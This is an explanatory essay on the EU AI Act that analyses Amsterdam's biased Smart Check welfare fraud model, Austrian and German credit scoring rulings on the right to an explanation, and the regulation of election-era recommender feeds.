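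The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers' selections, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly selected women and Dutch nationals more often.

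To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

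### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often than people without children, a bias the city had never checked for.

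The system probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the cases in that data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have reduced the flags by raising the threshold above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias much harder to explain.

Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, while the article published by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel. If there was no parallel review, the city could only compare the model with caseworkers' earlier work on other applications.

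Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Members of the project team wanted another year to improve the model, but the team's manager conceded that they could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project in autumn 2024. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

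### Why Smart Check would be high-risk

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Amsterdam could have argued that Smart Check did none of this. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, explains that one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

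The Commission does not accept that argument. Its help page for the Act, *Essential Services*, gives an almost identical example, in which a system flags applications for possible fraud and a human case handler then takes over. The system is high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. By contrast, a tool that translates applications can be exempt, and one that only suggests which office should handle a case is not covered at all.

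The exemption in Article 6(3) also excludes systems that profile individuals. Smart Check profiled applicants by using personal data to predict how likely they were to have submitted an incorrect application, so it would not qualify.

The Commission's view could still change, because it published its guidelines on high-risk classification only as a draft, on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). But point 5(a) is worded broadly enough that a court would probably agree with the Commission about Smart Check.

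Amsterdam developed the model and put it into service for its own use, so it would be both provider and deployer and would have to meet both sets of duties. These duties are in the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke.

### Managing risks and checking the data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must first try to remove or reduce these risks through design, then control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "acceptable". The provider judges this first, and an authority may review its judgement. Before launch, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

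Article 10 requires the provider to examine where the data came from, what they are supposed to measure, whether they represent the people the deployer will use the system on, and whether they could lead to discrimination. For Smart Check, this should have raised two questions. One was whether a model could learn from data in which most cases deserved investigation when most real applications did not. The other was what "deserved investigation" meant, since the city admitted that its staff interpreted the label subjectively.

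Checking for discrimination can require sensitive data, because a developer cannot measure whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Article 4a therefore allows providers to use such data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, extended this permission to deployers because their actions can also cause bias (recital 9).

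The provider records this work in its technical documentation, which it gives to authorities on request. Claimants have no right under the Act to see it.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The Act requires providers to look for bias but does not define how to measure it. The choice of measure can determine which group the system appears to harm. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check.

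| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

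No correction could have made the groups equal on every measure. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not, whatever the applicant's nationality. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applications, it flags 420 correctly and 120 wrongly, so 22% of its flags are mistakes. Among 1,000 Dutch applications, it flags 329 correctly and 159 wrongly, so 33% are mistakes. Applications that do not deserve investigation are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, but a flag is more likely to be wrong when the applicant is Dutch.

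Correcting one bias can also worsen another. After the developers reweighted the data by nationality, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that the model could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background, and that such combinations are hard to check.

Under Annex IV, the provider must explain in the technical documentation why its performance measures are appropriate. An authority could therefore question Amsterdam's choice of measures, but a claimant would probably not know that the city had made one.

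### Documentation, logs and instructions

The technical documentation required by Article 11 is the fullest account of a high-risk system. It covers the main design choices and trade-offs, the origin of the data, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups, and potentially discriminatory effects. The provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an applicant complained about an investigation, a log could help the city find out which version of the model had flagged her. The logs remain with the provider and deployer unless an authority asks for them.

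Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must include the system's tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce it, how to interpret the output and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. The instructions for Smart Check could have included a warning that the training data contained too many problem cases and that the model might therefore flag too many people. In Amsterdam, one department would have written the instructions for another. If a software firm sold the same model to 50 towns, a small town might know about the model's errors only from the instructions.

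Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no figures. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life. Smart Check performed differently in the pilot than it had in earlier tests.

### Human oversight

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Amsterdam wrote working instructions and trained its staff to reduce this tendency.

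Oversight of this kind works best on individual cases. An employee who opens a flagged application may see that nothing is wrong and send it back for normal processing, but cannot tell from a single file whether the model wrongly flags women more often than men. Detecting that requires testing and monitoring that compare the results for hundreds of applicants.

### How the provider approves its own system

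Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and changing the AI system, managing data and reporting incidents. These procedures must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. A small firm may use a simpler system than a large one.

The provider then carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outsider involved. For a welfare system, Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation.

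If the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE marking. This mark also appears on toys and electrical goods, though for software it can be digital. On a welfare system, it means that the provider has declared the system compliant, not that an independent body has tested it.

Providers assess systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III in this way, which covers everything on the list except biometrics. Recital 125 of the Act gives the reason: professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risks here are different, so lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". There are two main situations in which an outside body, called a notified body, may have to take part:

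- *Biometric systems*, such as the supermarket's emotion recognition cameras. The provider may assess these itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. For systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.
- *Products under Annex I*, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

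A notified body can demand further tests, run its own, inspect the training data and refuse a certificate. A camera system that estimates whether shoppers are satisfied may therefore face a stricter assessment than a model that flags welfare applicants for fraud investigation, though the consequences are usually more serious for the applicants.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If Amsterdam had retrained Smart Check after launch to remove the bias against women, it would probably have had to repeat the procedure, unless it had planned for that change in the original assessment.

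### What the public can see

Before launch, the provider must register the system in an EU database, and a public authority must also register its use of the system. Entries for welfare systems are public, while those for policing, migration and border control are in a restricted section.

The provider's database entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. It also includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, where a journalist or welfare organisation can read the accuracy figures written for deployers. The public authority adds summaries of its impact assessments. The database does not contain the full technical documentation, the training data or the logs.

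Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch register shows how such information can mislead. The city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and identified suspicious applications better than staff did. The pilot undermined both claims. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains them. Providers must keep their entries in the EU database up to date, but unless someone checks, optimistic early claims can remain public long after the evidence has changed.

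### The city's duties as a deployer

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The deployer must also tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

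Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how people will oversee the system;
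- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, the deployer can reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law may already require.

Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment of Smart Check and consulted the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council had written that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate".

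Article 27 would not have changed this, because it does not require the deployer to consult the people affected or to abandon a system that they reject. The provider's risk management would not have settled the matter either. Article 9 covers only risks that better design, development or information can reasonably reduce, and the council did not want a better model. It could have argued under data protection or administrative law that the city had no good reason to score every applicant, but the high-risk rules mostly do not address whether a system should be used at all.

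### Monitoring after launch

The provider must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use. If the provider finds that the system no longer complies, it must correct, disable or withdraw the system. It must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination against welfare applicants could qualify.

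This duty matters most for a model like Smart Check, whose bias against women appeared only when the city used it on new applicants. When the provider and deployer are separate, each can notice such a problem, but Amsterdam would have been both and so would have been monitoring itself.

Under the Act, a pilot might count as "testing in real-world conditions", which has its own rules. The provider registers the test, but only authorities can see the entry unless the provider agrees to publish it. The public could therefore know less about a trial on real applicants than about the finished system.

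### Which faults the rules could catch

The table compares the high-risk requirements with a simple notice telling claimants that AI helps to select applications for investigation.

| Problem with Smart Check | High-risk requirements | Notice to claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with far too many problem cases | Data checks before launch | Would not reveal it |
| Subjective labels in the training data | Data checks before launch | Would not reveal it |
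| Bias against non-Western nationals in the first version | Bias tests before launch | Would not reveal it |
| Too many applicants flagged | Tests on realistic data, or monitoring after launch | Might lead to complaints if many people are investigated |
| Bias against women and Dutch nationals in the pilot | Monitoring after launch | Would not reveal it |
| Bias against parents | Tests, but only if someone decides to compare parents with others | Might lead parents' groups to ask for figures |
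| Doubts about scoring applicants at all | Little help | Lets people object |

A woman under investigation cannot tell from a notice that the model flags women too often, because that bias is visible only in totals across many cases. She might notice that the city has the wrong number of addresses for her, but only if she also learns which information the model used.

A notice is more useful for the last problem in the table, because people who learn of the system can ask their city council to justify it. But Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's council, learned of Smart Check only in the month the city planned to start the pilot, after years of work on the system. A notice to claimants at the start of the pilot would also have come too late to influence the design.

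Lighthouse Reports learned much more than it could have from a notice, because the city handed over the model and ran tests for the journalists. The Act gives this kind of access to authorities, but not to journalists or claimants.

### Can providers be trusted to assess themselves?

The case against self-assessment is that a provider that has spent years on a system wants to use or sell it, and so has little reason to look for faults that would prevent that. Amsterdam stopped its project anyway, but its officials feared another scandal and were under unusual public scrutiny. A software firm with a contract to fulfil might have chosen more favourable tests.

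Self-assessment is still better than what some authorities have done. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency CNAF confirmed it had never audited its model for bias. Under the Act, a provider must carry out such checks, document the results and take legal responsibility for them.

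An outside review does not guarantee a good result either. Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission all approved Smart Check before the pilot. But outsiders also found the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for. This suggests that independent assessors are most useful when they can run their own tests and choose what to test for.

The Act provides some safeguards. Market surveillance authorities can get full access to a system's documentation and training data and, in some cases, its source code. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. These safeguards are a reasonable answer to the objection only if authorities have the staff to examine systems before the systems' errors harm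 many people.

### Technical standards and questions of rights

Much of the Act's language is vague, so the Commission asks European standardisation organisations to write detailed technical specifications called harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

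This works well for technical matters such as the format of a log, but it is harder to defend for bias. If standards writers chose one of the four measures in the fairness table, or set the largest permitted gap between groups, they would be deciding how to divide the burden of mistaken investigations. IJmker said questions such as "What is bias?" belong to politics or ethics and are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

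The Act partly addresses this worry. It calls for balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, and providers do not have to use the standards. If a standard does too little to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but only if the EU has not published a standard for the same requirements and does not expect to soon. Equal treatment law also still applies, so a city that met the standard could lose a discrimination case.

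A standard could also avoid the most political choices by requiring providers to calculate all four measures for every relevant group and publish them in the instructions for use. Elected officials would then have to explain why they preferred one measure to another. But somebody would still have to decide which groups are relevant, and in Amsterdam nobody at the city thought to include parents.

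### Why late standards delayed the rules

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because delays in the standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, a provider has to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and describe its solution in detail. If an authority disagrees, the provider may have to redesign a finished product or pay a fine.

The problem was worse for biometric systems, because a provider that cannot use a standard or common specification must have its system assessed by a notified body, and the framework for appointing those bodies was also late. Applying the rules in August 2026 could have kept some providers off the market because no notified body was available to assess their systems.

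This reasoning is less convincing for welfare systems. Their providers assess their own systems with or without a standard, and Amsterdam tested its model for bias in 2022 without one. Lawmakers could have introduced a basic duty to test such systems earlier and delayed the more detailed requirements until the standards were ready. Instead, they postponed the rules for all Annex III systems.

Some claimants will wait longer for the protection of the high-risk requirements. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use on 2 December 2027 until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts using a fraud-scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could run it on applicants for more than two and a half years before the requirements apply.

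## A refused phone contract and the right to know about the decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the credit agency that carried out the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, gave the woman herself information showing that her credit standing was very good.

CK, as court documents call her, could challenge the check because the operator had told her about it. Her rights came from the GDPR's rules on decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act adds a notice and a right to an explanation for people whose case a human decides with the help of AI, but the notice becomes compulsory only in December 2027.

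### An order that nobody enforced

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting".

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing it, but decided that the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

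CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was true. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this the law required.

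### The explanation she can demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people who are subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, even if the agency's calculations are complex.

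The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might tell CK, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer. Under the judgment, this kind of comparison is only one explanation that a court could find sufficient, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, presents it as something the company must always provide. Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow either.

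The explanation is supposed to help people use their other rights. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, they can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If CK learned that the agency had the wrong address for her, she could have it corrected. If she learned that her sex had counted against her, she could complain of discrimination, though none of these rights guarantees her a phone contract.

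The agency must also explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one that led to the refusal. But the CJEU did not give her a general right to see the expert's full list, so she may be unable to check the explanation herself. This matters in her case because the Vienna court had already seen clear signs that the agency's earlier information was false.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

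As a rule, Austrian law excluded access if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see, but it may not deny her all information.

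The consumer law commentary describes this as a welcome first step but points out that consumers still have no direct right to the protected information. That limit applies only to information the company claims is secret, and CK is entitled to an intelligible explanation in any case. The bigger problem is delay, because a company can claim secrecy and leave the authority to examine the claim while the customer goes without a phone contract or a loan.

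The ruling did not end CK's case either, because the national court has to decide the dispute itself, as the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains. More than five years after she won a final order, CK had to go back to the court in Vienna to find out what the agency would tell her.

### When a score counts as a decision

Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that the phone operator made the decision, since the operator refused the contract. The German credit agency SCHUFA had used this defence against a woman identified in the documents as OQ. After a lender refused her a loan, SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method in general terms. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

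In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that defence for scores on which lenders rely heavily. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that, in those circumstances, calculating the score was itself the decision.

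Otherwise OQ could have been left without an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank would have made the decision but could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 prohibits decisions of this kind unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the judgment, a credit agency whose scores are decisive therefore needs one of these grounds to calculate them, and it must also give an explanation to those who ask.

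The ruling does not cover people whose score is only one factor among several. If a bank employee considers the score alongside an applicant's payslips and savings and makes a genuine choice, the decision is not based solely on automated processing. The applicant can still ask for her data, but the special right to an explanation of an automated decision probably does not apply.

### The notice in Article 26(11)

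Under point 5(b) of Annex III to the AI Act, AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score are high-risk, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. This category is not limited to loans, so it probably includes a check for a phone contract. However, a simple formula whose weights the agency's staff chose may not be an AI system. The GDPR is broader in that respect because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

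Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The duty applies even if a human makes the final decision.

In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the provision does not specify when the deployer must inform people or how prominent the notice must be. Article 50(5) requires information to be clear and distinguishable, but only in the notices under Article 50. A bank could therefore try to comply by adding a sentence to its loan conditions. Recital 93 of the Act suggests that the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding. Article 26(7) is firmer for employees. It requires employers to inform them and their representatives before using a high-risk system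 at work.

For high-risk systems used in law enforcement, the EU's data protection rules for police apply instead. These rules let member states delay, restrict or omit information, so a suspect may learn of the system much later or never.

### The explanation in Article 86

A notice gives the applicant a reason to ask questions, and Article 86 gives her a right to some answers. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Four conditions apply:

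- the system is on the Annex III list, but not in its section on critical infrastructure;
- the deployer took the decision on the basis of the system's output;
- the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition is fairly easy to meet, since it depends on CK's own view of the harm. But EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. She would therefore have to rely on the GDPR first. Article 86 matters most to people when a human decided their case with the help of AI.

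It may also give them less than CK can demand. An explanation of the system's *role* could be that a low score prompted an employee to look more closely at the application, which is useful but does not explain why the score was low. A bank that bought the system may know little about it beyond what is in the instructions. The CJEU could interpret "meaningful" as strictly here as it did in CK's case, but it has not yet had to decide.

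The second condition could also reopen the gap that the CJEU closed in OQ's case. If a credit agency runs an AI system and sends a phone operator only a score, the agency is the deployer, but the operator takes the decision. Read literally, Article 86 would then give the customer no right against either company. A court could avoid this by treating a decisive score as the agency's own decision, as the CJEU did under the GDPR. If the score was not decisive, that argument is much less certain, and the customer would have no right to an explanation under either the GDPR or the AI Act.

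Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not give people a right to have a human reconsider their case. A person who wants to challenge the decision needs another legal basis, such as equal treatment law, consumer law or an appeal against a public authority.

### How these rights differ from a chatbot notice

| Information | Who must provide it | What the person learns | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
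| Chatbot notice, Article 50(1) | The provider, through the system's design | That she is dealing with an AI system | Trust it less, or leave |
| Notice of a decision, Article 26(11) | The deployer | That a high-risk system makes decisions about her or helps to make them | Ask for an explanation, or complain to an authority |
| Explanation, Article 86 | The deployer, if she asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Look for grounds to challenge the decision |
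| Explanation, GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, including an agency whose score is decisive | How the company actually used her data to reach the result | Demand human intervention and contest the decision |

A customer who knows that a helpdesk is a chatbot can decide how far to rely on its answers. CK had no such choice, because the operator was the one relying on the score. Knowing that a machine had calculated the score did not get her the phone contract, and it helped her only because she could take the matter to an authority and then to court.

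A chatbot notice fails if the customer overlooks it or trusts the chatbot anyway. She may receive and fully understand a notice of a decision, but it still achieves little if the explanation is vague or challenging the decision takes years.

One applicant's explanation, like a notice, is unlikely to reveal discrimination across many cases. Article 77 of the AI Act offers some help by letting public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain a high-risk system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle whether someone's rights were breached, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. A refused applicant who takes her explanation to an equality body could prompt an investigation that she could not carry out herself.

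### Decisions that people do not know about

The best-known court ruling that supports telling people about such systems comes from the Netherlands. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. If SyRI flagged someone, a "risk report" could lead to an investigation.

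The government announced SyRI projects in its official gazette, but the law did not require it to tell people individually that the system had processed their data or produced a report on them. The government also kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a report they did not know existed. It concluded that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion, and that it breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

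The argument is convincing for individual cases. Someone who does not know about a risk report will not ask to see it, correct a wrong address in it or point out that a former partner has moved out. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is similarly weak without the notice in Article 26(11), because people rarely ask a bank to explain the role of a system they have never heard of.

SyRI also shows that people can challenge a system without individual notices. Civil society organisations and a trade union federation got its whole legal basis overturned in court, which a single benefit claimant contesting one report would have been unlikely to achieve. They needed public information about the system more than individual notices, so for similar challenges, the public entries in the AI Act's database of high-risk systems may be more useful than the notices required by Article 26(11).

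### Whether notices lead to challenges

New York City requires a similar notice in hiring. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to select candidates or employees. They must commission an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing notice could mean that the employer used no such tool, considered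 its tool exempt, or ignored the law.

A New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, but the auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. They also found that the city's hotline misdirected most of their test calls about the law.

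Too few employers in New York published notices, and complaining was too difficult, for the evidence to show whether candidates who receive a notice act on it. The evidence does show that a complaints system works badly when the people expected to complain must rely on the employer to tell them about the tool. A candidate who receives no notice usually has no way of knowing that she should have received one.

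Article 26(11) covers systems that only "assist" in a decision, so employers cannot avoid it, as they can in New York, by arguing that the assistance was not substantial. But a provider can still claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk label under Article 6(3), and a deployer that accepts this claim will send no notice. (Most credit scoring and much recruitment software cannot use this exemption, because they profile people.) Authorities would therefore do better to check the deployers of listed systems than to wait for complaints.

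CK and OQ are evidence that some people challenge a decision once they know about it. They are hardly typical, though, because most people would not spend years in court over a contract worth €10 a month.

### Labels first, decisions later

The AI Act's duty to give notice of decisions, in Article 26, will apply to systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027, because the amended Article 113 postpones all of Chapter III, Section 3 for those systems. The duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes have applied since 2 August 2026, 16 months earlier.

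The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so if Article 113 is read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. In that case, an applicant could already demand an explanation from a bank that used an AI credit score. SRD Rechtsanwälte advise companies to check the date for each obligation rather than assume that all of them have been postponed.

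The bank would have two good replies. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes a credit-scoring system high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Second, a system that the bank already uses would fall under the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2). The second reply may read the exemption too broadly, because a literal reading would also suspend the duty to tell people about emotion recognition, a duty that the European Commission treats as already in force. No court appears to have decided the question, so applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

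Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and Article 111 "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU, a website on AI liability. His criticism is fair for systems used by private companies, which have no final deadline, unlike those used by public authorities. The exemption covers the notice as well as the testing, so a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may never have to tell applicants about it under Article 26(11).

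The Commission proposed the delay. The official justification, in recital 2 of the European Union's amending regulation, is that standards and national supervisory structures were late. This argument is much weaker for Article 26(11) than for technical tests, because a bank does not need a standard to tell an applicant that it uses AI.

A better defence of waiting is that deployers can't send the right notices until they know which systems are high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in May 2026. That may justify waiting in borderline cases, but credit scoring is not borderline. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European association, states without qualification that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

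The Commission can also point out that since 2018, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR have required companies to tell people about solely automated decisions without being asked. People in CK's position therefore lost little from the postponement. It mainly affects people whose applications are decided by a human with the help of an AI system. If a bank refuses such an applicant a loan today and she asks the chatbot on its website why, the AI Act already requires the chatbot to identify itself as a machine, but Article 26(11) does not yet require anyone to tell her that AI helped to make the decision.

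## A recommender system with public effects and no disclosure duty

A video platform with 50 million users in the EU uses a recommender system to choose which clip each person sees next. In the week before an election, the system fills users' feeds with angry clips about immigration and shows little about housing. The clips are genuine, and nobody at the platform wants to help a particular party. The system may still affect what millions of people have in mind when they vote, yet the AI Act does not require the platform to tell them anything about it.

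If the Act required disclosure wherever AI could harm the public, this system would be an obvious candidate.

### Why Article 50 does not apply

The European Commission lists recommender systems among those that do not interact directly with people, so Article 50(1) does not apply. Its Guidelines require interaction to have a "genuine conversational or responsive character". A feed comes close to that description because it changes the next clips when a user lingers over one. But Article 50(1) is meant to prevent people from mistaking an AI system for a person, and hardly anyone makes that mistake with a feed.

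Article 50(2) does not apply because the recommender only selects and ranks existing content. Small changes to the product would create disclosure duties. An assistant that discusses what to watch would have to identify itself as AI, and if the software wrote a summary of each clip, the provider would have to mark the text as AI-generated. Either feature would probably affect the election less than the ranking does.

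### Why the feed is not high-risk

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude general recommenders, while acknowledging that these "have the potential to influence political opinions". A system that can influence elections or voting behaviour is covered only if it is intended to do so.

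Oddly, the feed that 50 million people watch is not high-risk, but an AI tool that compares a voter's opinions with party programmes and names the closest match is high-risk even if only 3,000 people use it before a mayoral election. A specialised recommender that targets political advertisements is also high-risk.

The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) recommends that the final guidelines go further and treat recommenders tuned to prioritise, suppress or amplify electoral content as a separate high-risk category. This would cover a platform that quietly favoured one candidate. It might also cover a platform that demoted false claims about polling times, so the guidelines would need to distinguish the two.

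EPD also points out that a general-purpose chatbot seems to fall under point 8(b) if it lacks safeguards against giving voting advice. The draft does not call for comparable safeguards in general recommenders. This difference is hard to justify because the chatbot's provider may have no more intention of influencing an election than the platform does.

### What the Digital Services Act requires instead

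The European Commission refers to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to explain the main parameters their recommenders use to rank content. Under Article 27, the explanation must cover the most important criteria, why they matter, and any options for changing them. Only micro and small companies are exempt. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not profile the user.

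Telling a user that the feed favours clips similar to those she has watched to the end is more useful than telling her that "AI selected these videos". But the platform puts this explanation in its terms and conditions, which many users will never read. The Commission would not accept a chatbot's notice that it is AI if it appeared there.

The DSA's systemic-risk duties cover the design of recommenders and do not depend on users reading anything. The largest platforms must assess these risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them, and must pay for an independent audit. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) apply these duties to elections. According to EUbusiness, platforms should, among other measures, adapt their recommenders to give users more control and to limit the spread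 of content that threatens the integrity of the vote.

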